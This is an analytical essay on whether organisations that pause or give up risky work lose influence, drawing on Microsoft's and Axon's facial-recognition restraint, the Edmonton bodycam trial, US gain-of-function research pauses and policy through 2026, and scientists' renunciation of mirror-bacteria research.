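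On 11 June 2020, three days after IBM's letter, Smith said that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". Because the refusal depends on a condition, it is also a pause on one use. Microsoft had no such sales to lose. It wasn't clear whether the promise also covered federal agents. Within a week, the ACLU published emails showing that Microsoft had tried to interest the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency, in the technology in 2017 and 2018.

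The condition was also stricter than SB 6280, the law Microsoft had just helped to pass. Smith had praised that law as a breakthrough in March, but by June Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to police even in Washington State until Congress acted. This may have been a real change of mind after George Floyd's death, or a way to press for a single national rule, which Congress has not passed.

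From June 2020, Microsoft and IBM both wanted federal rules on police use of facial recognition. Microsoft still had its researchers, products and other customers, but it had no more success than IBM in getting them passed. This is the fairest comparison between the two companies, because SB 6280 became law ten weeks before IBM left the field and so can't show how leaving affected IBM's influence.

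Microsoft later limited what its software does for all customers. In June 2022 it announced that its Face service would stop inferring emotions and attributes such as sex, age and hair. These features were closed to new customers immediately and to existing ones a year later. Microsoft's reasons included the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and the difficulty of reading them from faces across cultures. It still offered face recognition to customers whose intended use it had approved.

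The European Union has since banned systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, apart from medical and safety uses. Microsoft's decision probably didn't make much difference, because Europe's data protection authorities had called for a broader ban in June 2021, a year before the company acted. It might have helped a little by showing that a large supplier could manage without the feature.

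### Axon's ethics board

Axon, formerly TASER International, sells Taser stun guns, body cameras and the software that stores the cameras' footage. In 2018 it set up an outside ethics board to advise it on AI products. By the time of the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board had eleven members, including police chiefs, lawyers and technologists. They could question Axon's engineers about unreleased products but could not block them. Several civil rights advocates had declined to join, partly because members had to sign confidentiality agreements.

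Those who did join argued that by influencing Axon from the inside, they might influence policing more widely, because Axon was a major police technology company.

The board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras. The camera moves, the light is often poor, and the errors fell unequally on different groups. The board would not reconsider whether its use could ever be ethical until the technology was at least far more accurate and worked equally well across races, sexes and other groups. It also said that no place should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process, and that developers should first have evidence of a benefit.

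The board asked Axon to commit "not to proceed with the development of face matching products", but Axon accepted a narrower limit. Its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, said that Axon would not be *commercializing* face matching on its body cameras "at this time", and that its AI team would keep evaluating the technology (*Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019)). The staff who worked with the board nevertheless described this as an agreement not to develop such products (Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*).

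The board has a better claim to influence than most advisers because it gave clear advice and Axon publicly followed most of it. But Axon also faced outside pressure in the same direction. San Francisco had banned city use of face surveillance the month before, and Oakland and Somerville were close to doing so, as the digital rights group EFF pointed out at the time. Axon also had no finished product to give up. According to the board, body camera batteries could not support continuous face scanning through a shift.

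Axon also encouraged other companies to consider holding back (MIT CSAIL, 2019). That May, Rick Smith had said that competitors such as Motorola already sold facial recognition to police (Quartz's *Axon, the maker of police body cams, won’t pursue facial recognition*).

### The board breaks up over a drone

In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small pilot of a drone that could fire a Taser. Police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan. It wanted to place armed drones in schools and other likely targets, and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. Axon had not consulted the board on this version, and members had pleaded with it to hold back.

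Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon’s ability to be a responsible partner" (the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022)). They still thought they had done some good, and the first example they listed was the decision on facial recognition. Axon halted its Taser drone project as they left (MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022)).

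In Hirschman's terms, exit seems to have achieved within days what voice had not, although there was also a public outcry and it is uncertain how much credit the members deserve. By resigning, they lost their access to the company. They had valued the "unparalleled view" it gave them of what police suppliers were thinking of building, and had used it to warn legislators and the public. Axon later relied on a new body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, and when facial recognition came back, the people who had set the conditions for it were outside the company. This supports the warning that those who leave lose influence, at least for advisers.

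### The Edmonton trial

On 2 December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of body cameras with facial recognition. Rick Smith called it "early-stage field research", not a product launch. He wrote that Axon had paused in 2019 but "never stopped working", continuing its laboratory research throughout (Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*). He wanted to test outside the United States first and apply the lessons to later evaluations, including American ones.

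An Associated Press article, which the Daily Herald ran as *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, described the trial's design. About 50 officers wore the cameras during daylight hours in December. The software compared faces with two watch lists. One listed 6,341 people whom police had flagged as, for example, violent, armed or likely to escape, and the other listed 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant. The software searched only when an officer had switched the camera to active recording, which was supposed to happen during an investigation or a call. Officers were not told about matches, which trained staff reviewed later at the station. The trial could therefore measure how well the system worked without the risk of officers making an arrest based on a false match.

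Axon did not build the face recognition model and would not say who had. In April 2026, CBC News obtained documents that identified the supplier as Corsight AI, an Israeli company. The documents also showed that a "critical fault" had stopped all matching for a week, and that police had asked to extend the trial by three weeks into January (Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*). It is unclear whether they got the extension.

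No results appear to be public yet on how often the cameras were wrong, or about whom. In April the chair of the city's police commission, its civilian oversight body, said the force would report on the trial before going further. R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), published that November, describes the trial and the controversy but gives no findings.

The force's legal authority is also in dispute. It sent its privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner on the day of the announcement. The commissioner said the force needed her approval before starting the trial, and the police disagreed (Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*). The police commission had reviewed the plan in September 2025 and raised no objection. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues that the trial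 had no legal basis. She called it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026)).

Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the ethics board, did not oppose a pilot in principle. He told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations, and that he wanted more evidence that the technology had improved since his board found it unreliable. He also objected to police and a supplier deciding the matter without local legislators, and said Axon had found an agency willing to go ahead.

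The trial does poorly against the board's 2019 conditions. Rick Smith wrote that the technology had become "significantly more accurate", but Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. The democratic process consisted of a police commission's review and a privacy assessment that arrived on the day of the announcement. The board had discussed a "most wanted" list as one possible use, but it had in mind a small group, and 7,065 people is a lot for one city. Axon did keep some safeguards the board cared about, including human review and a strong preference for missing a listed person over misidentifying someone else.

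### Restraint or market position

Axon's restraint lasted six years and probably had some effect, because most police forces don't have a feature that the dominant supplier leaves out, even where the law allows it. If Axon had quit body cameras in 2019, its customers would have gone to other suppliers, and Rick Smith had already named one that sold facial recognition. So staying in the market did more to keep face matching off body cameras than leaving would have. IBM's share of police business was too small to give it comparable power.

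But Axon held back while the product worked badly and many cities were hostile to it. Once it thought the technology was good enough, it began testing, and by then it was judging for itself whether the board's conditions had been met. Its stated reason was that facial recognition is already in use and "if anyone should be exploring it, it should be Axon", which resembles the warning about leaving. Motorola, Axon's main rival, is a counterexample. It told the Associated Press that it could also add face recognition to its body cameras but had chosen not to use it for "proactive identification", though it didn't rule this out for the future. In December 2025 Axon was ahead of Motorola in testing the feature, even though Axon had promised to set an example.

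Axon's market position has held up better. It beat Motorola to a contract for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's body cameras, and signed a contract with Toronto in late 2025 without competition (Azizi Kashi (2026), in *U.S.-based companies lobby police departments across Canada about body cameras*). In October 2026 it announced a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models (Axon (2026)). Face matching isn't among the listed features, but Axon says the extra power is partly for AI features it has yet to develop. Axon therefore gave up very little by pausing. That doesn't prove the pause was a marketing exercise, but it makes the pause weak evidence of what Axon would do if restraint became expensive.

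Laws have a mixed record as a substitute for company refusals. California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras took effect in 2020 but expired in 2023. Washington State's law is still in force. Police there need a warrant or an emergency before their cameras can alert officers to people on a watch list, whatever Axon sells.

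## Pauses in gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2026

Flu virologists are a better test of the warning about giving up research than IBM, Microsoft and Axon, which mostly gave up sales or particular uses. The virologists stopped doing disputed gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. They stopped voluntarily in 2012, and the US government made some of them stop in 2014 and others in 2025 by withholding funding.

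### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a flu virus that people occasionally catch from birds. Of the 854 human cases on record by 2016, 52 per cent were fatal, according to Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*. The virus has not caused a pandemic because it hardly spreads between people.

In 2011 two groups of virologists each produced a modified bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals whose response to flu is closest to a human's. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. Their work undermined many researchers' assumption that bird flu could not easily adapt to mammals (Popular Science's *A New Moratorium on Research Into Engineered Avian Flu*). The airborne strains were not very deadly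 to ferrets, so the results did not show that a human version would kill half of those it infected.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both studies. Late in 2011 its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only advise, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave key details out of the two papers, in case someone used them to make a weapon. In March 2012, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers, the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both had appeared by the end of June.

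### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

On 20 January 2012, while the papers were still on hold, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on work with the live strains that already spread between ferrets. They did not offer to delay publication. Fouchier admitted that he and the other organizers feared the government might stop the research, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). CIDRAP is a research centre at the University of Minnesota, and its director, Michael Osterholm, sat on the advisory board.

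The pause was weak evidence that the researchers would make sacrifices, because both groups had already finished the experiments that caused the dispute and two months is not long in a laboratory. But it had official support from the start. The board's chair, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka, and NIH promised to observe the pause too. Nancy Cox, who ran the influenza division of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, also signed *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012).

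Four weeks later, in February, the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva on what to do next. It had invited people who were directly involved in the two studies or knew about them (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2012)). The 22 experts included Fouchier, Kawaoka, Cox, Keim and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded the work (CIDRAP's *FLU NEWS SCAN* (2012)). They agreed to extend the pause and that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full (CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012)). Full publication went against the advisory board's recommendation, but the board changed its mind the following month. Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had stopped their experiments in January, therefore helped to set the international position on their own papers.

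The pause now depended on a condition, which was that the relevant authorities had to decide how laboratories could do the work safely. The virologists did not write these rules themselves. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, described where they stood that October:

- **The Netherlands.** The government's commission on genetic modification thought the conditions in Erasmus Medical Centre's original permit were still appropriate.
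- **Canada.** The public health agency required level 4 containment, the strictest there is.
- **The United States.** A government advisory committee had reviewed the conditions but not yet published its advice.
- **WHO.** It had issued guidance in July, after informally consulting scientific bodies and laboratory experts in human and animal health, as *Update 1* (2012) records. Laboratories that could not control the risks were to refrain from the work.

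The virologists decided when these conditions were good enough. On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists, including Fouchier and García-Sastre, declared the 369-day pause over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. The United States and Japan had not finished their reviews, but the scientists thought it unreasonable to wait for every country.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the end of the moratorium on modified H5N1 research "premature and irresponsible". He said that nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits, and that handpicked panelists, along with scientists and funders involved in the work, had dominated the WHO and NIH meetings (CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013)). A milder editorial in *Nature*, quoted by MDedge, noted a perception that people with "vested interests in the outcome" had dominated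 the debate.

Ebright's complaint is among the best available evidence that the virologists lost no influence by pausing their research, because he would have had little to complain about if they had.

The signers gave up little else. The pause covered one kind of experiment, and WHO's experts wanted research on naturally occurring H5N1 to continue during it. No signer is known to have lost a grant or an advisory post because of the pause. Fouchier had money from outside the United States and expected to restart within weeks, telling a radio reporter, "It certainly will not take months" (WFDD). Kawaoka depended on American money, so he had to wait for American rules.

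Those rules came in February 2013. NIH had drafted a framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments to fund, and had asked flu researchers from around the world to comment on it at a workshop in December 2012, while the research was still paused. Fauci said that NIH revised the draft in response to their comments and the public's. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces all later US policies on such research back to this framework. Each policy defines the experiments that need special review, lists principles that they must satisfy, and requires someone above the funding agency to decide.

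Whether the virologists would have had this influence without the pause is less clear. NIH would surely have consulted them anyway. But Fouchier had thought a government ban was possible, and the pause gave officials a reason to wait. It probably helped the virologists, as the voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research in 1974 had helped scientists shape their own rules. The warning that labs lose influence by stopping has little force when everyone expects them to resume soon.

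### The Cambridge Working Group and the funding pause

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had a series of accidents. CDC staff mishandled anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storage room on the NIH campus. In July, 18 scientists and legal and policy scholars calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group published a statement calling for experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens to be curtailed until there had been a quantitative and credible assessment of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. Several hundred people later signed the statement.

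Many of the group's members had never done such experiments. Its best-known member, Marc Lipsitch, was a Harvard epidemiologist. Others, such as Ebright, worked in laboratories but on different problems. In Collins and Evans's terms, most had interactional rather than contributory expertise. Fouchier, Kawaoka and other virologists responded by forming their own group, Scientists for Science, which argued that the research was essential and existing safeguards were adequate.

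Critics also lost seats on the biosecurity advisory board that same month, when NIH dismissed eleven long-serving members, including Osterholm, who had signed the Cambridge statement.

Three months later, on 17 October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers already funded for such work to stop. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by NIH, describes how the White House also began what it called a deliberative process on the risks and benefits, for which the analysis was written. Nature reported that the advisory board was about to hold its first meeting in two years, with Lipsitch as a speaker.

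The Cambridge group had asked for a halt and an assessment, and the White House ordered both, which is some evidence of the group's influence. The accidents are the obvious rival explanation, because they worried officials directly and also prompted the group's statement. But they don't explain the form of the decision quite as well. The accidents involved ordinary handling of known pathogens, so a government responding only to them could have tightened laboratory inspections and left gain-of-function research alone. Someone had to connect the accidents to that research, and the critics had been doing so in public for months. The group probably deserves part of the credit, though the White House never said who influenced its decision.

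In 2014, people without laboratories in the field, some of whom had just been removed from the relevant committee, got more of what they wanted than people who had both a laboratory and a committee seat. But their success was temporary. The advisory board concluded in 2016 that some gain-of-function research should not be done at all because its risks outweighed its benefits, but it left most decisions to case-by-case review, as did the policy that followed. In December 2017 the US health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals for research that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, and NIH lifted the pause the same month. The framework had the same structure as the one that flu researchers had commented on in 2012.

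In early 2019 journalists revealed that the department had approved new experiments under the framework, including work by Kawaoka and Fouchier. It had not told the public or explained how it made its decisions (*Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*). The critics had won a pause, but the rule that ended it was much closer to what the virologists wanted.

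### From review to prohibition

The Covid-19 pandemic reopened the question, partly because the United States had funded work in Wuhan that altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19. The rules have changed several times since. The table gives the number of projects affected at each step, where that number is public. When the 2014 pause ended, Francis Collins, then director of NIH, gave the figures for it.

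| Date | What changed | Projects stopped | Projects exempted or approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause for influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | 21 | 10 exempted, half on flu and half on MERS |
| December 2017 | Case-by-case review by the health department | None automatically | 3 reviewed by 2022, at least 2 of them approved |
| May 2024 | Wider review policy, due to start a year later | None, because it never took effect | None |
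| May 2025 | Executive order suspends "dangerous" gain-of-function research | 40, with 172 more flagged | No public figure |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding | The 40 stay suspended, and NIH has added at least a few more | No public figure |

The 2024 policy drew on the widest range of people. The advisory board spent more than a year on its recommendations and took comments from outsiders, including Lipsitch and his colleagues, who thought its first draft left a lot unaddressed (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The board could have up to 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

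The White House then published rules for risky pathogen studies that were narrower than the previous year's proposal, which had alarmed many scientists (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Even so, Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus and called them clearer than the old guidance. He was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about the risky experiments it approved (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

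Universities prepared to comply with the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that called for an immediate end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). Lipsitch supported the order cautiously (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health), while other experts thought it vague and too broad. Reason (2025) reported that September that the science office had missed its deadline. As a result, researchers had a suspension but no policy for more than a year.

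The U.S. Government issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. It bars federal agencies from funding research that could seriously harm society if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules mostly relied on lists of pathogens, but this policy covers any biological agent.

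If a project might have one of these outcomes, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. The government must publish the names of the body's members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Researchers who fail to report dangerous work can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote that agencies would no longer be able to grade their own homework, according to a *Science* report translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

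The wording of the seven outcomes closely follows a list that the advisory board, whose members included many working scientists, published in 2007 to help identify research that needed extra care. The government's 2012 policy used much the same list to trigger a review. The scientists' definitions have lasted almost twenty years, through several changes of president, but the government now uses them to define what it will not fund. People who write a safety norm can therefore keep some influence over its language even after they lose all control over its purpose.

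The ban is not yet fully in effect. The review body was due in October, and agencies' guidance to research institutions was due in mid-November. The policy also gives departments until January 2027 to issue their own guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance is out and the review body exists. The ban doesn't cover research funded only with private money, and the government thinks extending it to that research would take an act of Congress. Institutions that receive federal funds must still report such work.

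NIH had been willing to fund virologists' gain-of-function experiments, after review, since 2017. Virologists lost influence through the argument over where Covid-19 came from and then an election, and the 2025 halt came afterward. A halt imposed by someone else is often a sign that influence has already gone, so such cases can easily make the warning that labs lose influence by stopping look better supported than it is.

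### Skills and people

The pauses offer a rough test of how fast expertise decays. After a year away, Fouchier needed a few weeks to prepare his laboratory. After the three-year pause that began in 2014, he and Kawaoka both had proposals good enough to pass two layers of review. Neither seems to have been locked out of the field, in Cohen and Levinthal's sense.

But both men ran large groups that went on studying flu in other ways, and NIH exempted nearly half of the projects it had stopped. The exempted MERS work included adapting the virus to infect mice so that researchers could test drugs and vaccines. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers were the most likely to lose out, because their contracts can run out before a pause ends. Nobody appears to have counted how many of them changed subject or moved abroad. The evidence from senior scientists therefore shows that a well-funded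 group can survive a pause of one to three years, but it shows little about how anyone else fares.

The 2025 suspension may turn out differently. It covers more subjects and has no end date that a laboratory can plan around, and the underlying ban is meant to be permanent. A group that worked only on banned research has no reason to keep staff trained for it.

### Foreign laboratories

One version of the warning is that if the United States stops paying for risky research abroad, it may lose its say over how foreign laboratories do it. The events of 2013 partly support this. The United States was the largest funder of flu research but had not settled its rules when the voluntary pause ended (Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*). Investigators in the Netherlands, Canada, China and elsewhere could go back to work without waiting for those rules (Scientific American's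 *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*). Fouchier did so with money from other funders while his American grants stayed on hold.

American funding had never given the United States full control over Fouchier, though. Dutch authorities issued his permit, and in 2012 the Dutch government made him apply for an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. His laboratory therefore remained under Dutch regulation after the American funding stopped.

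The Wuhan Institute of Virology is a stronger reason to doubt that funding research gives the funder much influence. The institute received American funds through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation, on terms that gave NIH a right to the records. NIH asked for the laboratory notebooks but did not get them. In 2023 the health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, but the institute still did not hand them over.

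The 2026 policy gives up this kind of leverage in some countries and tries to use it in others. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in "countries of concern", which include China. Elsewhere, they may fund research that could pose a threat only if the laboratory can meet American oversight standards. A foreign laboratory that wants the money thus has a reason to follow the rules, unless it is in a country where agencies can't fund it. In October 2026 NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned its members from hunting for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction that researchers think conflicts with the network's purpose (SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026)).

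It is too early to know whether foreign laboratories will take over work that American ones have dropped, or become more careless. No international body can stop them. In November, *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) described oversight as still "overwhelmingly national and fragmented". Countries were then negotiating a WHO system for sharing pathogens and had not yet settled its language on biosecurity. An American government that wanted a worldwide ban would have to persuade other governments, and the policy only "encourages" them to stop. It might be more persuasive now that it no longer funds the work, but it would have more to offer if it still paid for some of their research.

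### Who should write the rules

Many virologists and microbiologists argue that people who don't do the work write rules that nobody can follow. The suspensions of 2025 are their best example. About half of the 40 projects were on tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Officials had flagged 12 of them under the part of the order on resistance to treatment. Drug resistance is one of the main problems in treating tuberculosis, so a rule that stops research on it could do real harm.

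The 2026 policy is vague. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, objected that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results, 虎嗅网 reported. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training than prohibit research (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). A critic quoted in Infection Control Today (2026) asked "who chooses who sits at the table" on the new review body.

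Critics reply that practitioners have a conflict of interest. Evans and his co-authors argue that scientists are badly placed to judge the risk of misuse, because that risk often depends on security questions outside their field or on classified information. Scientists also need publications to advance their careers. In 2005 the advisory board unanimously approved a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, and the editor of *Science* said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it. Evans isn't neutral either, since he was a founding member of the Cambridge Working Group. But the concern applies even to researchers acting in good faith. Osterholm called Fouchier and Kawaoka two of the best researchers in the world for this work, and still didn't want their full results to reach people who might be less careful.

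The record since 2012 partly supports both sides of this question. Officials consulted practitioners closely on the 2013 framework. Its 2017 successor led to only three reviews in about five years, and the public learned of the approvals from journalists. The White House's 2025 order extended to tuberculosis research.

The virologists' argument has a gap, however, because spotting an unworkable rule evidently requires a good understanding of the research but not doing it. Lipsitch has never run a gain-of-function laboratory and has wanted tighter controls for more than a decade, yet he noticed the same fault in the 2026 policy that Gronvall did. He said the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Virologists who stopped these experiments should also be able to spot such faults if they kept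 up with the field as closely as Lipsitch has.

Whether they could act on it depends a lot on how the government interprets its conflict-of-interest rule. The new review body must include microbiologists and molecular biologists. Active virologists can serve if a conflict means having a stake in the proposal under review, but most can't if it means having any federal grant for work on dangerous pathogens. Under the second reading, a scientist who had given up such work would be easier to appoint than one who had continued.

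## Scientists who gave up mirror life and led the campaign against it

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses.

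Berg had already set aside an experiment of his own. In 1971 his laboratory was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and carry tumour genes into people. Berg still joined the DNA, work that later earned him a share of a Nobel Prize, but he held off on putting it into bacteria.

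Berg's circle then helped write the rules. Their letter had asked the National Institutes of Health to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting, which Berg chaired at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants agreed that most of the work could restart if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. The new committee based its guidelines on that agreement. David Hogness, a Stanford colleague of Berg's who had signed the letter, led the group that wrote an early draft, and the final version came out in June 1976.

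These scientists don't seem to have lost any influence by stopping. But like the flu virologists of 2012, they stopped only some experiments, for a short time, and never left the field. The scientists who gave up mirror life are a harder test, because they don't plan to go back to it.

### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property chemists call chirality. With few exceptions, life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror organism would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Somebody would have to build it, because evolution could not produce one from existing life. A cell that swapped its molecules a few at a time would stop working long before it finished.

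Given suitable food, a mirror bacterium would grow just as an ordinary one does. The worry is about how it would interact with everything else. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a warning published in *Science*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Mirror proteins resist the cutting-up that lets an immune system examine fragments of an invader, and in experiments they did not reliably trigger antibodies.
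2. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and immune defences normally clear them. If those defences failed, mirror bacteria could multiply inside many kinds of animal, perhaps fatally.
3. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might not be able to eat them. Mirror bacteria would find less food, because many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. But *E. coli* and many other bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness at all, so their mirror versions could too.
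4. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through soil and water like an invasive species, and keep infecting people, animals and crops.

A laboratory could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. Adamala and her co-authors thought this would not be enough, because once such a bacterium existed, someone else could fairly easily engineer the dependence away.

Much of this is uncertain, since there is no mirror bacterium to test. McCarty and Moorhouse note in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the technical report published with the warning, which runs to about 300 pages, contains the words "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. Later computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, according to Ireland (2026) in *Danger in the mirror*, but the evidence that immune systems would miss them is weaker. Glycans, the sugar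 chains that help an immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, vary in handedness between species, so an immune system might notice a mirror bacterium after all.

The danger is also distant. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary living bacterium from non-living parts. In April 2025 some of the authors gave a talk to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In their slides, included in the National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025), they estimated that mirror bacteria were 15 to 30 years away at the current pace, and more than ten years away even if someone spent $500 million to $1 billion.

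### From a grant to a warning

Chemists had known about the risk for decades. In 1992, after a team in California made a mirror version of an HIV enzyme, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski of Purdue University warned in a letter to *Science* that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. They advised anyone hoping to make one to think hard about this first.

Their advice had little visible effect. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation made two awards "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The awards, to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale, totaled nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Public funders in Europe and China also supported work toward mirror cells.

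The researchers on the American project included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who builds synthetic cells, and Michael Kay of the University of Utah, whose laboratory had made a working mirror protein of 312 amino acids in 2014. Both had hoped to help create mirror life. Common Dreams reported that Adamala gave up that goal in 2023, a year before the warning.

From about 2020, Neal Devaraj of San Diego and Farren Isaacs of Yale met every few months with a philosopher, a social ethicist and a bioethicist to discuss the ethics of working with mirror molecules. The five described these meetings in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025). Yet they had not specifically considered the most important question about where the work might lead, whether anyone should make mirror bacteria, until a much larger group invited Devaraj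 and Isaacs to join it in 2024.

The larger group had 38 members and was co-chaired by Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate, and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute. Most members were at first sceptical of the danger. By December 2024 they had concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to refuse such projects, and wanted to prevent anyone from making a mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins complete enough to build a cell.

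They did not ask for new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They also thought much research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. Adamala, Kay, Devaraj and Isaacs all signed.

The four of them therefore gave up only one goal, and did so conditionally. This is closer to a partial refusal than to an exit, because they stayed in synthetic biology. Nobody seems to have taken their place. Two of the signers wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Ireland (2026) reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that there were still no groups known to be working on it in July 2026.

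### What followed, and whom it binds

Scientific bodies responded quickly, with help from some of the authors through a new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which convenes and sponsors meetings on the subject. Eleven of the authors form its advisory committee. The fund requested and sponsored a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). WHO also published *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published *Mirror Life*.

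| Step | What came of it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, February 2025 | Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks | Nobody |
| Meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, June 2025, and the University of Manchester, September 2025 | Specialists discussed the risks and the technologies that might lead to mirror life | Nobody |
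| Workshop at the National Academies, September 2025 | Speakers disagreed about the risks and about where to draw lines | Nobody |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium | Nobody, since the committee only advises |
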